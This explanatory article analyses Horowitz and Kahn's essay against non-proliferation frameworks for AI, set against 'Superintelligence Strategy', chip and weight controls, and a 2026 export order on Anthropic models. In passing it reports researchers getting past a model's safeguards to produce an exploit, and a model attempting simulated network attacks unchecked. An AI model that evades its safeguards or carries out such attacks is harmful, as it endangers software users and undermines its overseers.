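# "Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance": the 2025 essay by Horowitz and Kahn, its arguments and the replies

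## The essay and the proposals it opposes

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) is an essay by Michael C. Horowitz and Lauren A. Kahn, two American researchers on technology and security. AI Frontiers, an online platform for expert commentary on AI, published it on 27 June 2025. Horowitz and Kahn argue that governments should not model AI governance on non-proliferation, the policy of stopping a dangerous technology from spreading to more states or groups. Their reasons are that AI has uses across most of the economy, that it has no ingredient states can withhold as they withhold enriched uranium, and that its strategic value grows by degrees, whereas a first nuclear weapon changes a country's strategic position at once.

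Horowitz was then a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, where he directed Perry World House, a centre for global affairs, and a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank. Between 2022 and 2024 he was a deputy assistant secretary of defense and ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities, according to the host's introduction in *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), an episode of the podcast Horns of Dilemma. Kahn was a senior research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The essay opens with a disclaimer distinguishing their views from those of the Defense Department.

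### The nuclear regime

Nuclear non-proliferation relies mainly on an inspectorate, a set of rules among exporters, and the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). In the years before the treaty, US officials expected the bomb to spread quickly. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought that eight more states, including Sweden, Australia and Japan, might have it by 1973, and that the cost of getting it might fall by a factor of two to five. That prospect brought Washington and Moscow into a tacit partnership, and serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965.

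The result was a bargain in which states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them. The five that had exploded one before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promise to negotiate towards disarmament and not to pass their weapons on. All parties keep the right to civil nuclear energy.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is older than the treaty. It grew out of "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civil nuclear technology under international supervision. The agency promotes nuclear energy, and its inspectors check that nobody has diverted nuclear material from civil use to weapons. The NPT obliges its members without nuclear weapons to accept those inspections. If inspectors find a breach, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council, but it has no power to stop a weapons programme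 itself.

Earlier in the chain, most of the states that sell reactors, fuel and enrichment equipment sell only on conditions, and they coordinate their rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), for example, describes US arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive fuel for light-water reactors and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. This is possible because power reactors run on fuel far below bomb grade, so a country can have the electricity without taking the steps that lead to a weapon.

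Nine states have nuclear weapons today. Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, credits the non-proliferation regime with keeping the number at nine, though American security guarantees to countries such as Japan and West Germany surely helped too.

### Who drew the comparison

Horowitz and Kahn open with an interviewer asking Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. The exchange appears to be from a conversation in Paris in February 2025, which Gee (2026) transcribes in *Letters #314/315*. Hassabis answered that he worried about such scenarios "all the time". He wanted a new institution like CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, for joint international research on the last steps towards artificial general intelligence,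 meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He also wanted one like the IAEA to monitor projects and distinguish the sensible ones from the risky.

Hassabis was not confident of getting either. He told the Paris audience that something like the UN would be ideal, but that geopolitics made it look unlikely. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) reports that in the same week he said rules for AI work only when most nations agree to them, and that agreement was getting harder. So he was closer to his critics about what the international community can manage than their opening paragraph suggests. By July 2026 he was asking Washington to take the lead. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes his plan for an American body that would screen the most advanced models and could coordinate an industry-wide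 slowdown if dangers mounted.

The second target is "Sam Altman and others at OpenAI". The fullest statement of their view is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which Altman signed with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. The three expected that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for efforts to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute (the computing power that specialised chips supply), would come under an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, limit how widely developers deployed their systems, and set security requirements. Tracking compute and energy use would help it find such projects. Companies and open-source developers below the threshold would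 need no licence and face no audit. Individual countries would decide matters such as what an AI may say.

In the same post, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever also suggested, more loosely, that the leading developers might agree to cap the yearly growth of AI capability at the frontier, with the new agency backing the agreement. The three did not propose to stop superintelligence altogether. They thought that would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

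Bill Gates is a weaker example, because Horowitz and Kahn quote him only for comparing AI to nuclear technology and do not say he proposed an institution. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported his remarks at Stanford in 2019. He said the world had not had many technologies "that are both promising and dangerous", and pointed to nuclear energy and nuclear weapons. The Stanford Daily's *Bill Gates, Gov. Gavin Newsom speak at unveiling* reports that he added "so far so good" about the nuclear case.

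Finally, Horowitz and Kahn refer to unnamed researchers who have looked to the IAEA or to Atoms for Peace as models. *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, a two-part series on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that analysts often draw on nuclear governance and that some proposals build explicitly on Eisenhower's.

These people mainly used the nuclear case as a model for inspection. Neither Hassabis in Paris nor the three OpenAI founders asked for a treaty that would divide the world into countries with advanced AI and countries without it. Hassabis came closest to non-proliferation in the ordinary sense when he asked how to give good actors access to AI and restrict it for bad ones. The essay's title is therefore somewhat broader than the proposals it cites. This difference matters because an argument that nobody can keep AI from spreading refutes a plan to inspect AI projects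 only if the inspections depend on controlling the spread.

The proposals may depend on the nuclear analogy to some degree. IAEA inspectors can count uranium and plutonium because both are physical, scarce and traceable. For much the same reason, the OpenAI founders hoped that tracking compute would make an AI agency workable.

### The argument in steps

Horowitz and Kahn do not number their premises. Put in order, with the unstated links filled in, the argument runs like this:

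1. **Generality.** AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity. Most of its uses will be commercial, or military without being weapons, such as software that supports decisions. The most important geopolitical use of nuclear technology is a weapon.
2. **Excludability.** Excludability is the extent to which access to a resource can be restricted or controlled. Plutonium and enriched uranium have it to a high degree. AI has no such input: advanced chips come closest, and control over them is leaky and temporary.
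3. **Continuous value.** Even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position. The value of AI varies with how well it performs, so mere possession settles little.
4. **What the nuclear regime needs.** The regime is "essentially an export cartel on nuclear materials", and a cartel works only while its members control something that outsiders cannot get without them. It also relies on a global consensus about nuclear danger that has no precedent.
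5. **Cost.** Time and energy that go into an "IAEA for AI" are lost to more promising approaches, chiefly standards and the upgrading of institutions that already exist.

Horowitz and Kahn conclude that attempts to govern AI with frameworks taken from nuclear non-proliferation are unlikely to succeed, and that policymakers should base governance on the characteristics of AI itself.

The claim that such a regime would fail depends on premises 2 and 4. Without premise 4, the lack of a counterpart to uranium would be one difference among many. Generality matters to the harm that controls could do, because a rule that keeps AI from a weapons designer may also keep it from a hospital. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article makes this point more sharply than Horowitz and Kahn do, arguing that nuclear programmes have a clear line between civil and military activity, at enrichment to bomb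 grade and the reprocessing of plutonium, and that AI has none. Premise 3 concerns the stakes. If the first bomb changes everything, a regime that lets one through has failed. If value comes by degrees, a partial failure does less harm, which is not obviously a reason against trying.

Horowitz and Kahn also limit their claim. They allow that a breakthrough to superintelligence might give its creator a lasting first-mover advantage, the all-or-nothing effect that premise 3 denies, though they call the concept "ambiguous and unproven". They write that the risk of AI helping unskilled people towards weapons of mass destruction deserves to be taken seriously, but they doubt that anyone has shown it to be real. They also accept that export controls, which forbid or license sales of goods and knowledge to foreigners, can make competitors take longer to catch up. But they reject the hope of using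 those controls "to completely lock down technology diffusion".

A reader who claimed to have helped establish the non-proliferation agreements of the 1970s and 1980s commented beneath the essay that its conclusion was right but its reasons were poor. The commenter argued that the treaties were possible because Washington and Moscow each knew how the other built its warheads, roughly where it stored them and how it would deliver them, and both knew that no third country could soon match either arsenal, whereas nobody has comparable knowledge of AI. The commenter also thought premise 2 too generous to the nuclear side, since nine countries have the bomb and control over the materials had "long been lost". The commenter's credentials cannot be verified, and the comment's figure of about 70,000 Soviet warheads is far above the usual estimate of some 40,000 at the peak. The point about knowledge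 holds regardless of the credentials, and Horowitz and Kahn could have used it as a fourth difference between nuclear weapons and AI.

### "Superintelligence Strategy"

The essay mentions neither "Superintelligence Strategy", the most prominent proposal of 2025 to borrow from nuclear strategy, nor the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then chief executive of the data company Scale AI) published the paper in March 2025, three months before Horowitz and Kahn wrote. To judge the paper by the essay's argument, readers have to compare the paper's proposals with the five premises.

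The paper has three parts: deterrence, non-proliferation and competitiveness. In its advice to the US government on the national AI Action Plan, the advocacy group CAIS AF said any robust AI policy must be based on all three.

Deterrence is the most original of these proposals. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither side could strike first and survive. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the reasoning in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. A state with sole access to superintelligence might quickly develop weapons that overwhelm its rivals, perhaps even cancelling their nuclear deterrent. Because the rivals could not trust a promise to use it peacefully, they would have a strong motive to sabotage the project before it succeeded, through anything from covert cyberattacks to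 physical strikes. They would also be able to, since frontier AI needs huge data centres that are hard to hide and defend. If every state expects this response, none has much to gain from racing for dominance, and the threat might hold long enough for states to agree on ways to verify one another's conduct.

The second part, non-proliferation, has a narrower aim than the NPT. It would use controls on chips and models to keep AI capabilities that could serve as weapons away from rogue actors, meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. The third part, competitiveness, is that states should use AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces.

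The two texts agree on one point. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue against a US "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, and Horowitz and Kahn reject the idea that the present resembles the years after the bomb's invention. Their reasons are nearly opposite. Horowitz and Kahn think AI is too unlike a bomb for the precedent to help. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that rivals would treat an American crash programme like a bid for a decisive weapon and would try to sabotage it.

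The disagreement is sharpest over premise 3, because MAIM presupposes that superintelligence could give one state an insurmountable lead. It extends to premise 2, since a policy of keeping capable AI from rogue actors works only if there is something to withhold. Premise 4 is harder to apply, because a regime that binds a few great powers to guard their chips against terrorists requires less, and needs a smaller consensus, than one that binds nearly every country.

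Hendrycks, the lead author on "Superintelligence Strategy", is also the editor-in-chief of AI Frontiers, which published the essay. His Center for AI Safety funds the publication, according to AI Frontiers' page on him. In September 2025 he and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the center, replied there to critics of MAIM. They did not mention Horowitz and Kahn, but one passage answers the charge that the nuclear analogy is faulty. Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that the parallel with mutual assured destruction was "pedagogical" and that the case for MAIM rests on features of AI itself. They pointed out that the nuclear balance works by retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM works by sabotage before a rival's project succeeds. If they are right, showing that AI differs from nuclear weapons does not defeat the deterrence part of "Superintelligence Strategy", and a critic would have to dispute their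 claims about AI.

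## Whether access to AI can be controlled as access to uranium is

How far a supplier can restrict access depends on whom it wants to exclude and for how long. A government may be able to keep a machine from a terrorist group but not from a rival power, or from the rival for two years but not for ten. Horowitz and Kahn say little about who should be excluded, and much of the dispute over their second premise depends on the answer.

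### Why a cartel needs an input

Nuclear exporters can attach conditions to reactor fuel because most of their customers can't get it elsewhere. If a customer could buy the fuel from a supplier that didn't impose those conditions, or make it cheaply at home, exporters who refused to sell would lose a sale and have little other effect.

In AI, chips come closest to giving suppliers that kind of control. The American company Nvidia dominates the design of the most advanced chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) dominates their production, using machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. A year after the essay appeared, TSMC still made almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

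Horowitz and Kahn still think chips are a weaker point of control than uranium. Smugglers have reportedly carried advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale despite tight controls. The dominant firms' lead is temporary, because Chinese companies have strong economic reasons to catch up, and expertise slightly below the frontier already spreads quickly. Better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. The compute-heavy approach may also stop producing gains, as Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, fears. Finally, a trained model is software that anyone who has it can copy, and companies earn money by making it widely available.

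Smuggling and Chinese competition weaken chip controls. The copying of trained models is a bigger problem for the cartel, because anyone who has a trained model doesn't need the chips to train one.

Export controls still give a country what Horowitz and Kahn call "a window of time before competitors catch up", which it can use to extend its lead or win more of the market. But controls also increase the incentive to develop substitutes, so the window tends to close.

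Horowitz and Kahn oversimplify the nuclear side of this comparison. They call plutonium and enriched uranium "specialized minerals" and describe nuclear technology as dependent on geographically concentrated raw materials, but uranium ore is fairly common and almost all plutonium is made in reactors. The plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium from spent fuel are scarce, as is the knowledge of how to build them. Even that knowledge has spread, since the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Enriched uranium, like a computer chip, is a manufactured product made with machinery that is hard to build. The remaining difference is that enriched uranium, unlike an AI model, can't be copied.

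### The case for treating chips like uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the same comparison and draws nearly the opposite lesson. Its chapter on non-proliferation has three layers. The first is compute security, whose goal is "to treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium".

Sellers of high-end chips would apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Firms with a good record might be exempt if they reported every resale and relocation. Officers would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, aided by cameras that reveal tampering, and owners would have to prove that they had decommissioned old chips. Unlike uranium, chips could also help enforce the rules. A chip can estimate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring how long signals take to arrive from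 known landmarks, and its firmware could shut it down in the wrong country. It might also need regular cryptographic permission to keep running. Hendrycks and colleagues say that these mechanisms would reduce smuggling but not end it.

The second layer, information security, protects research ideas and above all model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. Anyone who steals the weights can use the model and remove its safeguards. The measures include vetting staff, limiting who can access the weights, government testing of companies' defences, and an international ban on publishing the weights of models as capable as expert virologists. The third layer, AI security, covers models that the public can use. Developers would train these models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and verify the identity of customers who need fuller access, such as virologists.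 Governments would test the safeguards, and developers would be partly liable for serious misuse.

The first layer depends on compute being what matters for a model's performance. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95% between the compute behind a model and its score on standard benchmarks. They add that scaling laws, which relate compute to performance, have held across fifteen orders of magnitude.

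This is good evidence that more compute makes better models, but weaker evidence that denying compute keeps a given capability out of reach. If models were spread evenly over those fifteen orders of magnitude, and a typical model performed as if it had ten times more or ten times less compute than it did, the correlation would still be about 97%. (The benchmark comparisons probably cover a narrower range, which would leave less room for such differences, but a factor of two or three would easily be consistent with the correlation.) The compute needed for a given capability also falls over time, in a way that the plutonium needed for a bomb does not, and the correlation cannot show how fast. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page collecting the research institute's findings, includes a 2025 result that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within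 a year.

### States and rogue actors

The two sides are partly talking about denying AI to different groups. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep it from rogue actors. Under the heading "Superpower-Proof Information Security Is Implausible" in their chapter, they argue that defending model weights against the most capable states could take years and would drive out the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. They would rather the superpowers compete in producing chips and drones than have one of them try to be the only state with capable AI.

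Most of the evidence that Horowitz and Kahn give concerns China: smuggling to China, Chinese firms catching up, and states having less reason to stockpile chips. Even if all of it is true, a terrorist group might be unable to build a data centre, so a policy that China can evade may still stop a sect with a few million dollars.

But one of their points does apply to rogue actors. They suggest that open models close behind the frontier may be good enough for illicit activities, among other uses. A group that can download such a model doesn't need to smuggle the hardware to train it. Compute security then limits how many copies the group can run, which matters much more for a large campaign of cyberattacks than for a single question about a pathogen. The argument about rogue actors therefore depends mainly on the second layer, particularly the proposed ban on publishing dangerous weights. That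 ban needs China's agreement, since Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models. Hendrycks and colleagues hope China will agree, reasoning that no great power gains from armed terrorists, as Washington and Moscow once agreed about loose fissile material.

They also concede that non-proliferation "is not a permanent solution" and value it for the time it gives societies to prepare, for instance by hardening infrastructure and stockpiling protective equipment. Horowitz and Kahn allow for a similar window of time.

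### Eight kilograms, a data centre and a file

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone has made a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, which as metal would fill less than half a litre, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world's AI compute in January 2026 at over 15 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on an Nvidia chip from 2022. That compute draws more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City consumes. A training cluster of 300,000 H100-equivalents, a size chosen for illustration, would hold about 2% of the total and, at the same power per unit, draw about 200 megawatts, or 4% of New York's consumption.

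One example is Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over six hours. Running the model takes more hardware, since 35 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each would only just hold the weights.

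A computing cluster is far easier to detect than stolen plutonium or a stolen file of model weights, because it needs buildings, cooling and a power supply that are visible in satellite images. Stolen plutonium is hard to find once hidden, so inspectors concentrate on the plants that produce and handle it, and measure what goes in and out. A file of model weights gives off nothing that could be detected, and its owner still has the original after a theft.

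The order changes when the aim is to withhold access. Fissile material is the easiest to withhold, because each new bomb needs new material from a plant that few countries have. Chips are harder, since ordinary businesses use millions of the same chips that can train a dangerous model, and a smuggler needs only a small share of them. Weights can be withheld while their developer keeps them secret, but not once they are published. No tracking system designed to catch frontier training runs would detect thirty-five chips, which are about one in 400,000 of the world's stock.

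This helps those who want inspections more than those who want to deny access, because outsiders can see a rival's large training project but not a terrorist's copy of a finished model.

### What has happened to the chips

Cases that have reached court give some idea of how much chip smuggling there is. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. At about $30,000 a chip, that is roughly 5,000 chips, which is under 2% of the illustrative cluster but enough to run well over a hundred copies of Kimi K3. Known cases are a minimum, and nobody has a reliable total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its estimates for China.

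The official rules have also changed. The United States tightened controls on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and then in December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, the tighter H20 controls paused official Nvidia exports, and Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speed. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted this substitution. The H200 decision illustrates a difficulty they mention less, that the leading member of a cartel may decide to sell.

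Still, the controls have coincided with a very unequal distribution of AI compute. Epoch AI found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the AI compute it tracks at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The remaining 29% includes the chips owned by all Chinese companies, OpenAI, xAI and everyone else. These figures measure ownership, so they don't show how much compute Chinese developers rent in foreign data centres.

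### What has happened to the models

That gap in compute has produced a capability gap of months, smaller than would be expected if compute decided everything. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. For open-weight models overall, Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months from January 2026.

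The estimates are similar for cyber capabilities, where the danger from rogue actors is most immediate. The UK's AI Security Institute judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for earlier open models. In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind.

Half a year can matter a good deal. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes asked models to turn 41 known flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got through 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models.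 But it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying, and nobody can withdraw the model because its weights are public.

Some of the catching up may come from distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Laboratories also routinely use distillation on their own models, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from it. Whatever the share, distillation complicates excludability, because a developer can keep its weights secret and still lose part of what they contain through the answers it sells.

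### The order of 12 June 2026

In June 2026, the US government made the boldest attempt so far to withhold a model, using export controls to cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on 9 June, and they shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work.

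On Friday 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, requiring it from then on to get a licence before giving any foreign person access, wherever they were and even if they worked for Anthropic in the United States. The letter arrived at 5:21pm Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The programmer Willison (2026) was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute, and the replies stopped at 9:59pm.

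Reuters, which saw Lutnick's letter, reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that his stated reason was the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. The trigger was narrower. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but others could check it because the company named the models.

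The order's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce had never before treated an AI model as controlled technology. A rule of January 2025 had covered model weights, but the Trump administration did not enforce it. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to let it control such use. A customer with employees in Canada sued. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that none had to.

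Allies lost access along with rivals. The EU had just negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, as the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* recounts, and more than 100 American and allied security experts urged Washington to reverse the order. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. The practical damage was probably smaller than the reaction suggested. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), a commentary written a week into the ban, noted that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Fable 5 and remained available, and that open models were only months behind, though it treated cyberdefence as the main exception.

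The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, including their foreign employees, from the controls on Mythos 5, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). On 30 June, Commerce withdrew the controls on both models, which Lutnick confirmed publicly, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and quicker reports of serious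 breaches.

The episode counts against Horowitz and Kahn on one point. A model that runs only on its developer's servers is highly excludable, and a government can have it switched off worldwide in an evening, whereas no supplier can recall plutonium that way. But the control was hard to target because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, let alone a Chinese intelligence officer from a Belgian hospital. The customer checks that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend would have made a narrower order easier to carry out, though a determined intelligence service could presumably find an American to open the account.

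The episode supports Horowitz and Kahn on substitutes, because most of the capability the order withheld was still available through GPT-5.5 and the Chinese models. Mythos 5 was a better candidate for control, since Anthropic considered it better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the German Marshall Fund thought Chinese models were unlikely to match it soon. The lags that Epoch AI and UK AISI measured suggest that "soon" means about half a year. The White House's voluntary review of frontier models did not extend to open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

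## Whether AI is a weapon, and whether its strategic value comes all at once

Leaky controls may be good enough for an ordinary tool but far too weak for a weapon. So how much the smuggled chips and copied models matter depends on what AI can do and how much a state or group gains by having it.

### A general-purpose technology with dangerous uses

Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI "is not itself a weapon", although armed forces may put it into autonomous weapons. They accept that splitting the atom is not inherently a weapon either. But they expect weapons to be the exception among AI's uses, whereas nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, by their figure, and debates about it usually come back to the bomb.

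Horowitz was still thinking in these terms in 2026, when he said on Horns of a Dilemma that AI might be in every military system within a decade. He also said that people too rarely ask which algorithm, trained on which data, suits which job. A chatbot trained on the internet, for example, won't spot a Russian missile launch any faster.

Hendrycks and colleagues agree that AI has uses in virtually every sector. But they think comparisons with electricity or the printing press overlook the danger to national security, and they prefer to compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies. In their view, whether a technology with civilian and military uses should spread depends on whether it favours attackers or defenders. They think attackers have the advantage in biology, because a pathogen copies itself while a cure takes years to develop. They think attackers also have the advantage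 against power grids and water systems, whose operators may leave known software flaws unfixed for years. Software with frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser, is better protected.

This is a better test than generality, since a general technology can include a few very dangerous abilities. Chemistry is used everywhere, but governments still control the ingredients of nerve agents. Dangerous abilities are harder to separate from the rest in AI. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the UK AI Security Institute's view that hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy. This makes it hard to apply weapons-style controls without also restricting harmless users, and it means an ordinary commercial model may be able to do some of what a weapon does.

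### The comparison with physics PhDs

Horowitz and Kahn add that AI is only one of several things that can help countries acquire weapons of mass destruction. Having more physics PhDs is another, "and we don't regulate advanced degrees like we do weapons".

The comparison works best for nuclear weapons. A government that wants a bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and advice from a physicist or a chatbot cannot replace the plant that makes them.

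Governments do regulate some of what physicists learn. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment of its creation, even if a private citizen came up with it. In 2006 the UN Security Council, in Resolution 1737, called on all states to prevent specialised training of Iranians in subjects that would contribute to Iran's sensitive nuclear work. These rules restrict only a small part of physics. An AI developer does something similar when it trains its model to refuse certain questions about pathogens and answer the rest.

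The comparison is weaker for small groups. Horowitz and Kahn raise the worry that AI might give "low-skilled ne'er-do-wells" the knowledge to build such weapons, but answer it with a point about countries. AI may add little to what a country has because it can hire physicists, which a sect or a lone attacker usually can't do. A PhD also takes years and produces one person, who may refuse to help or report the plot. But once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run as many copies as that hardware allows and train the model not to refuse.

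Hendrycks and colleagues cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured over 5,000. They describe the cult as having limited expertise and suggest that a similar group with AI could do far worse. But Aum had several scientists with graduate training, including a virologist, and its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin caused no known casualties. This gives the PhD comparison some support, because it suggests that formal knowledge isn't enough without practical laboratory skill. However, an AI model that can explain why an experiment failed might supply part of that skill, and researchers have tried to measure whether it does.

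### The evidence on biological weapons

When Horowitz and Kahn wrote in June 2025 that the risk might be "merely hypothetical", there was already some evidence that it was not, which their essay doesn't mention. Hendrycks and colleagues had reported in March that some leading models without safeguards beat experts on numerous virology benchmarks. In April Götting and colleagues (2025), whose co-authors included Hendrycks, published the *Virology Capabilities Test*, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists scored about 22% on questions matched to their specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons.

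However, answering questions is easier than doing laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with AI models and others with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core series, compared with about 7% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the range of uncertainty included no effect.

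So "uncertainty" was a fair description of how much the models of mid-2025 helped beginners. The trial can't settle that question for the much stronger models of late 2026, or for people who already have some training.

It is also unclear whether safeguards will last in published models. In October 2026 UK AISI studied open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. It found the filtering effective and selective, but not necessarily durable under further training.

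### Binary and continuous value

Horowitz and Kahn call the value of nuclear weapons binary, because even the oldest bomb would transform the position of a state that had none. They put AI in the same class as machine guns and combustion engines, whose value rises continuously with performance. A language model from 2022 gives a country almost no advantage over another country with models from 2026.

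Horowitz and Kahn cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites at Natanz and Fordow in June 2025 to show how much a first bomb matters. But Iran had no bomb then, and its ability to enrich uranium already mattered enough for two countries to attack it. So although the first bomb adds a great deal of strategic value, some comes before it. More comes later, when a state can be sure that its arsenal would survive an attack and let it strike back. Horowitz relies on this himself in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), where he suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, may be more tempted to automate their nuclear forces because they feel vulnerable.

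AI's strategic value might also jump suddenly if superintelligence gave its creator a lasting lead, which Horowitz and Kahn concede is possible. They reply that AI is valuable well before that point, so acquiring it is unlike acquiring a bomb. That is true but doesn't rule out such a jump, since a technology can be useful at every stage of its development and still give a decisive lead to whoever reaches the most advanced stage first.

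### Superweapons and strategic monopoly

Hendrycks and colleagues think that advanced AI could lead to "superweapons". Some would bring "subnuclear dominance", letting a state subdue its adversaries without removing their nuclear deterrent. Their examples include a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, and next-generation drones. Others would bring a "strategic monopoly", in which one state could impose its will on all others. Sensors that made the ocean transparent would expose nuclear submarines, AI might pinpoint every mobile missile launcher, and a good enough missile defence would stop any missiles that survived a first strike.

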